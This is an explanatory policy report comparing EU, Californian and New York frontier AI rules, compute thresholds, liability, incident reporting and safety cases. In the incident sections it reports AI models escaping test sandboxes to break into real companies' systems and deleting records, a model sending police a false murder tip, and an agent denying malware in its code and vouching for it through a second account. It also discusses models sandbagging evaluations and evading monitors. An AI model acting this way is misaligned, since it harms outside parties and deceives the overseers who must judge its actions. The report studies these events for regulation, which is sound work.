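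Suppose a small firm builds a tool for ranking CVs on top of another company's general-purpose model. The tool is a high-risk system, so the firm is responsible for training data it has never seen. Without the Act's rules by model, the model's developer, which knows what is in the data, would have had no duty to tell the firm. The Act's list of high-risk uses also doesn't cover a person asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

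Lawmakers disagreed about how to regulate general-purpose AI. In December 2022, the member states' governments wanted to extend high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, which could have covered nearly all such systems. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead.

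The compromise, reached in December 2023, has two layers. Nearly every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give companies that build on it, such as the CV firm, the information they need. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the model.

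If lawmakers had applied the original plan to these models unchanged, Dolowitz and Marsh would have called it an inappropriate transfer. Lawmakers noticed the poor fit before the law passed and wrote new duties, which is closer to what Stone calls translation.

| | Rules by use | Rules by model (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers them? | A purpose on the list, such as hiring, credit or policing | Highly advanced capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations |
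| Who has duties? | Providers of the system and the organisations that use it | The model's developer |
| When? | Before sale or first use, and during use | Throughout the model's life |
| What must they assess? | Risks to health, safety and rights in that use | Large-scale risks from the model in any use |
| Who checks? | Usually the provider itself, then national authorities | The developer, often with outside evaluators, then the Commission's AI Office |

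Most violations of either set of rules carry the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The two sets overlap when a company builds a high-risk system on its own model. Under amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office generally supervises these systems as well as the models, even if the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. National authorities still supervise outside customers who use these systems.

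### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it may affect, and what harm those people could suffer. They must also explain who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then report the results to the national authority.

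The EU AI Act's duty to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and life and health insurers. A private employer that screens applicants with AI normally doesn't have to complete one, though hiring is the standard example of algorithmic discrimination. The employer must still follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell applicants about it.

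Article 27 doesn't require anyone to measure outcomes. A city could list bias against immigrants as a possible harm of its welfare software, assign an official to oversee it, and never compare refusal rates. Article 27 is weaker in that respect than the assessment in Colorado's 2024 act, which at least required metrics.

Like Colorado's form, this one would not work for a general-purpose model, because the developer would have to name the affected groups and the period of use for every customer. The rules by model keep the idea of assessing risks in advance but don't tie the assessment to one use.

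### The Code of Practice and discrimination

The Act describes developers' duties only briefly, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, "not AI systems". Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only this chapter. The 2026 amendments describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", but developers can still rely on the codes to show that they comply with the Act.

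A developer that signs the Code must write a safety framework much like those that companies had already published voluntarily. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the developer follows the framework at each major decision, such as a release or a large training run, by identifying the risks, estimating their likelihood and severity, and deciding whether they are acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must repeat the process with stronger safeguards until every identified risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, but even under the Code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

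The Code names four risks that every developer must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination is not on the Code's list of systemic risks, although the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks and early drafts of the Code named large-scale discrimination. Researchers also treated it as an obvious candidate. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce such risks, recruiting them from five fields that included discrimination and bias.

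The final Code requires developers to consider discrimination only as part of a broader duty to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer can decide that bias doesn't qualify, arguing that the legal definition covers only risks that come specifically from advanced capabilities. For example, a chatbot that tends to recommend lower salary demands to women could affect millions of users, but the developer could point out that a much older and weaker model might do the same.

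The rules by use don't cover that conversation either, because someone asking a chatbot for salary advice is not using a hiring system. If an employer ranked applicants with a tool built on the same model, those rules would apply. General discrimination law protects the woman in both cases, but only if she can discover the pattern.

The Code's short list can reasonably be defended because it makes developers concentrate on severe harms that nobody else is well placed to assess, and because a hiring tool's bias is easier to measure in the tool than in the model. But this division of labour depends on the rules by use being in force, and most of them are not.

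### The dates now in force

The rules by use came first in the drafting but will start later. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and the regulation itself give these dates:

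| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including fines for developers of such models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
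| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and policing, and the rights assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Union blamed missing technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only five countries had fully notified the Commission of a single point of contact, and three more had done so provisionally. The rules by use need many trained officials in 27 countries, while the rules by model have one regulator and cover a handful of companies. The Commission published the Code more than two months late, but before the duties began.

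The delay also creates an open-ended exemption for tools already on the market when it ends. If a provider starts selling a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly after that date. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same version. Systems meant for public authorities are exempt only until August 2030.

One change does help bias testing by letting providers of other AI systems and models process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases. New York's auditors often lacked such data. But the regulation states that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so developers can choose not to.

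### What 10^25 measures

The rules by model need a way to decide which models are advanced enough. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer does with decimal numbers. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model that do the work) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It is just over the European line and well below the 10^26 in California's law. The formula leaves out later stages of training, which have grown more important.

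The four-fifths rule in US hiring, like the Act's training-compute threshold, uses a single number to prompt further scrutiny. But the impact ratio behind the four-fifths rule measures the result of using a tool, so it can change when a different employer uses the same tool. Training compute measures an input, and it stays the same regardless of what safeguards the developer adds or who uses the model.

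The compute threshold determines which developers must look for a problem, whereas an impact ratio is evidence that there may be one. New York's definition of a covered hiring tool is a closer fairness equivalent, but employers could avoid it by saying they gave the tool's score little weight. A count of training operations is harder to dispute, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

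The number also ages, as the four-fifths rule does not. A ratio of 0.8 means the same today as it did in the 1970s, but a developer with better methods can get the same ability from fewer operations. If a capability takes $C_0$ operations today and methods become $g$ times as efficient each year, it falls below a threshold $T$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/T)}{\ln g}$$

years. With threefold gains a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would cross below 10^25 in about 2.1 years.

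### Frontier models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train than the higher threshold of 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. Compute still matters for experiments, but a single run's total has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

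California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26. In California, a company that has trained one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, but it has to publish a report with a new model only if that model is also above the threshold. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, commenting on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10^26. His compute figures are guesses, as nearly all outside figures are. Anthropic says outsiders had generally guessed too high.

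The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it relies on an objective count, which is less useful when only the developer knows it. An official who suspects that a model has crossed the threshold must ask the company or estimate the compute from the outside, and published estimates for a well-studied developer were wrong.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to the Chinese site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes its training is more efficient. That makes the recommendation more credible, though the lower threshold would also cover competitors.

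Lowering the threshold to Europe's level would help for a while. Nobody outside the companies knows how far below 10^26 "considerably fewer" is, so some strong models may already be close to 10^25. The European law handles this better than California's because its threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its capabilities and number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament. A developer above the threshold can argue that the presumption shouldn't apply to its model. California's threshold is part of the law's definition. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to that definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

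Replacing compute with another single measure might not help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's counterexample, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149). A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

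Kaplan would combine loss with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, whereas making a product less capable would lose it customers. That holds for general ability, but a model could underperform on a test for one dangerous skill without disappointing any customer. A capability threshold would also depend on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. A model can't influence its compute count, so compute still makes sense as a simple first filter, with a regulator able to add models that it misses.

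### Newsom's case for regulating deployment

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California's earlier frontier bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

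Kaplan's figures support the argument about size, at least for general-purpose models. The argument about deployment resembles the reasoning of the EU's 2021 proposal and has the same weakness. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack has not deployed it in a high-risk environment, and a model can be stolen even if it has no customers. Deployment rules also come too late for a model that its developer uses only internally. 机器之心 reports that by November Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. The EU's rules by model have some of the same gap, since they generally apply to models on the EU market.

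The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers would have had to give the attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn off models they controlled. A company that used a developer's large model to summarise emails would have had neither duty, though developers might have passed on the cost through higher prices.

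The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide, because 32 of the 50 leading AI companies are based in California. Newsom had cited the same figure to show how much the state had to lose from a bad law. He later signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold, so it was probably not his decisive objection.

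His argument is strongest for loss of control, which depends partly on what a deployer lets the system do. A rule about who may connect an AI agent to a power grid, and with what safeguards, would reduce that danger whatever the model's size. It would complement rules for developers, because the grid operator knows what the agent can access and the developer knows more about how it behaves.

### What other countries copied

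Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of the Act would spread beyond the EU through both forms of the Brussels effect. In the de facto form, companies sell their EU-compliant product everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining two versions. In the de jure form, other governments adopt similar laws. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for high-risk systems from large American companies.

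Several governments have drafted laws that resemble the EU AI Act. Like the EU's law, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates both uses and models. It puts duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring and lending, and safety duties on very large models, but its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that bans some uses, regulates high-risk ones and requires impact assessments. Canada's proposed law on "high-impact" systems lapsed in January 2025.

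Similar wording doesn't prove that a law copied the EU AI Act, since a legislature worried about biased hiring might independently list hiring as a regulated use. Pairing a list of uses with a compute threshold is stronger evidence of copying, because the EU came to combine the two in an unusual way.

Any government that did copy the list of high-risk uses adopted a template with no record of results, because no European company will have to comply with the duties attached to those uses until December 2027. The predicted de facto effect for high-risk systems can't be tested until then either. Most of the leading American developers of frontier models have signed the Code, but they also have to comply with California's law, and most had published safety frameworks before either law required them. That makes it hard to attribute what they now do outside the EU to the EU's rules.

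## Complaints, incident reports and loss of control

The EU and California want frontier developers to prevent harm, but they also specify what developers must do after something goes wrong. Discrimination law has relied on responding after harm occurs for decades. Someone complains, a court orders compensation, and the prospect of paying makes other employers more careful. This works only if people notice the harm and money or a new decision can repair it.

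### Complaints in discrimination law

In the United States, a job applicant who suspects discrimination usually has to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 days where a state or city agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC notifies the employer, may investigate and may try to arrange a settlement. If it doesn't sue, it sends the applicant a notice, and the applicant then has 90 days to go to court. A judge can order the employer to hire the applicant and pay lost wages. For intentional discrimination, the applicant can also win damages of up to $300,000 from the largest employers.

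In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the EEOC accused it of using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had exposed the rule by applying twice with the same details but different birth dates, and getting an interview only with the later date. The EEOC said the software had turned away more than 200 qualified people, most of whom presumably did not know why.

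A fixed age cut-off is about the easiest bias to catch by comparing two applications. If a tool took only a few points off older applicants' scores, the comparison would probably reveal nothing. New York's regulator received few complaints about hiring tools. In 2025 the EEOC decided to close charges based only on unequal effects, the usual form of software bias. Applicants can still sue over those effects, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

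### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that affect whether society can rely on liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, or needs safety rules in advance. Liability does better when the company understands the risk better than a regulator would, because the company can then choose the most sensible precaution. It does worse when the company couldn't pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Liability also usually costs less to administer, because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to check everyone.

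A simple formula captures the problems of payment and lawsuits. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the probability of a harm worth $H$ by $d$. Society gains from it if $c < dH$. A company that thinks only about lawsuits will take the precaution if

$$c < d \times s \times \min(H, A)$$

where $s$ is the chance that the victims sue and win, and $A$ is what the company can pay.

For a biased hiring tool, the weak point is $s$. Suppose an employer could spend $50,000 on testing and repairs that would cut the chance of $1 million in harm from 20% to 5%. The expected benefit is $150,000, so the work is worth doing. But if victims have only a one in ten chance of finding out and winning, the employer expects to save only $15,000 in damages and has no financial reason to do it. A court could compensate by multiplying damages by ten, but the federal caps limit this. The other factors suit liability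 fairly well, because employers hold the data and can usually pay. The most useful advance rule is therefore one that makes bias visible, such as a requirement for well-designed audits.

Liability is harder to apply to misuse. A developer could pay the victims of an ordinary fraud, but the victims seldom know which model the criminal used, and the developer can argue that the criminal was to blame. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by outsiders if they neglected security, and that AI companies should too. They also cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse weak filters by showing that its rivals' filters were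 equally weak. For a biological attack, though, $A$ becomes the problem, because no company could pay for a pandemic.

In a severe loss of control, both $s$ and $A$ fail. Suppose the harm is $1 trillion, the developer can pay $100 billion, and a safeguard would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth $5 billion to society but at most $500 million to the developer, even if every victim sues. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this gap between what injurers own and the harm they can cause. Capping liability does not close the gap. US law caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident at roughly the insurance available, but Kierans and colleagues note that this limits the payment, not the damage. Developers have other reasons to be careful, including their own survival, but those reasons don't make them take everyone else's losses into account.

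Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that advance rules alone also fall short, because regulators know too little about the risk. They know less about loss of control than about almost any other risk they regulate. But because a lawsuit after an irreversible event deters nobody, rules still work better than liability here.

### Incident reports in place of complaints

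If the victims can't complain, somebody else has to tell the authorities. California, New York and the EU give the duty to the developer:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same list | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code |
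| Who reports | The developer; the public may also report | The developer | The developer of a model with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Are reports public? | No, but the state publishes an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Not individually; a new state office reports yearly | No, they go to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities |

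Only the EU's list of reportable incidents could include discrimination, because it counts breaches of fundamental rights law. Otherwise, the reporting duties are much narrower than an ordinary complaints system. In California, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. Deception is reportable even if no one is hurt, but only if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An earlier version of New York's bill went further and covered a model acting on its own, or escaped weights, if the event gave evidence of increased risk.

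California's public reporting channel keeps part of the old system, but members of the public would seldom know that a model had caused an incident. Developers' reporting deadlines begin when they discover or identify an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report.

### The 2026 break-ins

Several developers found incidents in 2026, but mostly late. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during simulated hacking tests that a contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

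The search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR to investigate, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, including a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

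| Incident | Who noticed, and how long it took | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems (January) | Anthropic, after about seven months | The owners could shut it out, but only long after the event |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a firm with the same name as its fictional target | Anthropic, on 24 July; the earliest of the three July cases dates from April | The firm could change its passwords, but not take back copied user data; the model also deleted records |
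| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | The package registry removed it in about an hour; Anthropic found the resulting break-in on 24 July | The registry could withdraw the package, but 15 systems had already run it |
| Internal Claude research model enters one company's application | Anthropic, on 24 July | The model stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real |
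| Google's Gemini enters three companies (May) | Google knew by July and confirmed it in September | Each intrusion ended early, and Gemini reportedly took no information |
| A Meta model enters another company | Meta confirmed it in August, after a press report | Unclear from Meta's brief statement |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false murder tip (18 July) | Anthropic, after 72 days; it told the police nine days later | Almost everything, because no detective ever saw the tip |

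The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the intrusions. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia's police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it marked as spam, and called the two-month delay unacceptable. 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic's instructions had barred Claude from logging in or making purchases but not from submitting forms. A spam filter that nobody had designed for this purpose limited the harm. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned an innocent person.

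Outsiders did notice some cases. Hugging Face published its account of the OpenAI attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's own disclosure. The incident has led to a lawsuit. According to Willison, who keeps a log of accidental cyberattacks by AI models, outside researchers discovered in September that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks trading thousands of messages on public wikis. During a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute in late July, a stranger on the software site GitHub warned publicly that an agent's proposed code contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to vouch for the code.

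That exchange is the closest thing in the 2026 record to a complaint, and the agent responded by deceiving the people who had to judge it. The code's maintainers didn't accept the change, and the institute knows of no harm. But a complaints procedure depends on the accused being unable to invent witnesses on the spot.

Pressure from the press also mattered. According to Willison, Google thought its cases didn't warrant disclosure because they had done no harm, and it confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Fortune (2026) reports that The Information, a technology news site, broke the story about Meta. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague.

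California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of these cases. They caused no known death or injury, and nothing on the scale of a catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four break-ins, so they don't look like deception of the developer either. The law also covers only models above a computing threshold, and by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. The EU's Code comes closer to requiring a report because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, though a developer could dispute whether a test that escaped onto the internet was serious enough. The Philadelphia tip would not count under any of the three.

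In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that Congress can't wait for a more consequential incident before setting containment and disclosure duties. The office has a point about how incidents are defined, because a rule that applies only after someone is injured leaves out the failures we could learn from with the least harm.

### Small failures and the worst case

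There is a good argument that small incidents can prompt frontier developers to find and fix problems, as complaints do for employers. Publicity about OpenAI's failure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes such as blocking dangerous actions in real time and alerting staff. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations. OpenAI says its staff can now stop training immediately if a model goes online when it shouldn't.

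Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to discount signs that the targets were real. Clearer signs did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. A one-off report filed within 15 days would have recorded the July explanation, so a reporting rule should also require an update when a developer learns more.

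But lessons moved slowly between organisations. The same testing contractor, Irregular, was involved in cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the Google one as early as May. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July but didn't publish its findings until 30 July. From 25 to 28 July, the British institute deliberately ran Mythos 5 with internet access. A regulator that received prompt reports of near misses might have spotted the common contractor and warned the institute, but only if it passed on warnings promptly rather than in a yearly anonymised summary.

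Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, doubt that anyone can learn about loss of control from incident reports, because it becomes evident only when prevention may already be impossible. They propose measuring three contributing factors beforehand: a model's misaligned motives, its ability to cause harm and its ability to evade monitoring. Their score multiplies the three, so a model scores high only if all are present. They tested 13 models on 29 tasks and compared the scores with how often each model completed a harmful objective undetected in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.84 across models and 0.57 for individual scenarios.

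The result is encouraging for a first attempt, but it is based on only 13 models, and the failures happened in simulations with another AI model as the monitor. The researchers could not check their score against real loss of control because there are no known cases. Their method also relies on tests that a model may recognise as tests.

How much a regulator can learn from small incidents depends on whether they resemble the worst ones. Anthropic says its four break-ins were severe examples of behaviour it had already described in system cards, not a new kind of misalignment. This supports learning from small failures, but it also means the company's pre-release tests didn't predict the break-ins even though milder warnings were on record.

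Incident records are also skewed because a model that deliberately hid its actions would be less likely to appear in them, and that kind of model is the most likely to escape control. The models in Anthropic's four cases left their reasoning and actions in the logs. Even so, one type of monitor that Anthropic has since built, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

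Even an honest and complete record offers limited protection. Suppose each incident has a 1 in 100 chance of being irreversible, independent of the others. On average, 99 recoverable incidents would come before the first irreversible one, but there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the first ten is irreversible. If developers detect only a fifth of the recoverable incidents, they get about 20 warnings on average instead of 99. The odds may also worsen as models improve, so a reassuring record from older models is only weak evidence about newer ones.

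Developers across the industry therefore have to change their practices quickly after each warning. That requires a duty to search for incidents, reports on near misses, and a regulator that tells other developers what it learns. For ordinary failures, including the false tip and most of the break-ins, such a system could work much as complaints do. It can't protect anyone from an irreversible failure that comes early, so a government that wants that protection has to act before the model is in use, for instance by requiring approval.

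## Safety cases and licensing borrowed from nuclear power and aviation

Aviation and nuclear regulators require approval in advance. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design, and the operator of a British nuclear plant must explain in writing why the plant is safe before starting it up. Several proposals for frontier AI borrow from these industries. Their methods suit rare, severe harms much better than bias audits do, but they have sometimes failed in aviation and nuclear power, and AI developers have so far copied only parts of them.

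### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people. Most safety rules prescribe what a company must do, whereas a safety case requires the company to explain why its own design is safe, and the regulator can challenge that explanation.

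Engineers begin a safety case by listing hazards and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest. Then they state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and support each one with evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a test might show that a pipe survives twice its normal pressure. To claim that the pipe won't burst in an accident, engineers also need to argue that accident pressure would never exceed that level.

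Someone must then take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. The company revises the document whenever the design, use or available knowledge changes, until it scraps the system.

Safety cases can fail badly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had missed the main dangers and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and it is a good example of isomorphic mimicry.

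### A safety case for cyberattacks

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model can't give serious help to a cyberattack. It first has to define serious help. One definition is that a person with basic computing skills could use the model to break into a small company's network, but could not do so with a search engine and ordinary software. A short safety case might then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence and argument | Where the evidence runs out |
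|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has listed the main ways an attacker could use the model | Specialists reviewed past attacks, and most new attacks combine known steps | Attackers may find a way that nobody listed |
| 2. The test tasks are no harder than real attacks, so a model that fails the tests would fail in practice | Specialists tried both and compared the difficulty | Real networks vary, and some are easier to enter than the test version |
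| 3. The model fails the tests | It failed all 50 runs of each task, with skilled testers helping it | Fifty failures can't rule out a success rate of up to about 6%, and the model may have recognised the test and held back |
| 4. The model will not become more useful to attackers after release | The developer repeats the tests after each update | Outsiders may build better tools for the model the next day |
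| 5. If the developer is wrong, it will notice and withdraw the model | It monitors accounts and has practised a shutdown | It can't withdraw a stolen copy |

Only the third claim rests mainly on numbers, and those numbers mean little if the second claim is false. A careful writer would also acknowledge that the model may have held back during evaluation, record this as a "defeater" (a reason the argument might fail), and say what evidence would rule it out. Current methods for detecting evaluation awareness would provide only incomplete evidence.

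This kind of argument works only for fairly weak models. The developer of a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would have to argue instead that its safeguards stop attackers from using that ability, a claim that is harder to support.

Safety cases work better for narrower claims. Before a hacking test, for example, a developer could be required to show that the test network cannot reach the internet. Engineers know how to check that, and writing out the argument might have exposed the mistaken connection that let Claude models into outside companies' systems in 2026.

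### What the AI versions leave out

Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier models in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frontier safety frameworks. Proponents justify safety cases partly by their record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, object that the AI versions depart from the methods behind that record.

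Their main objection is that developers usually start an AI safety case after finishing the model, then argue that they can release it because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. An equivalent AI safety case would cover earlier choices, such as whether to train on material about weapons or adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

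Nuclear history supports this objection. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the builders of the Fukushima Daiichi plant chose the height of its seawall and the position of its emergency generators before construction began. Both choices made the 2011 disaster worse.

Feakins and colleagues also found missing arguments. In a template by researchers at the British institute, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. Other researchers have proposed separate safety cases for each stage of training, but these could miss problems that arise from the stages together.

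In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", or using established safety terms with weaker meanings. In their account of nuclear power, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and a safety case then shows that a plant stays within that limit. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to help set the limit, so the company chooses the limit it has to meet.

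They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a far lower target for designers. He thought engineers in a democracy should supply the numbers and leave the decision to others.

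Khlaaf and Myers West are right about who should set the limit, but they write mainly about military AI and want every assessment tied to a specific use. That works for software that selects targets but, like the EU's use-based rules, it misses someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack. They also treat the danger of models undermining controls as speculative, a view that is harder to defend since the break-ins of 2026.

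### What AI researchers can say in reply

The researchers who proposed AI safety cases had already conceded some of this. Clymer and colleagues said that they were concentrating on release decisions and that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. Buhl and colleagues wrote that it was still largely unclear what such safety cases would look like. Hilton and colleagues list open problems, including how far current training methods encourage deception. The British institute's researchers call their examples "sketches" and "templates".

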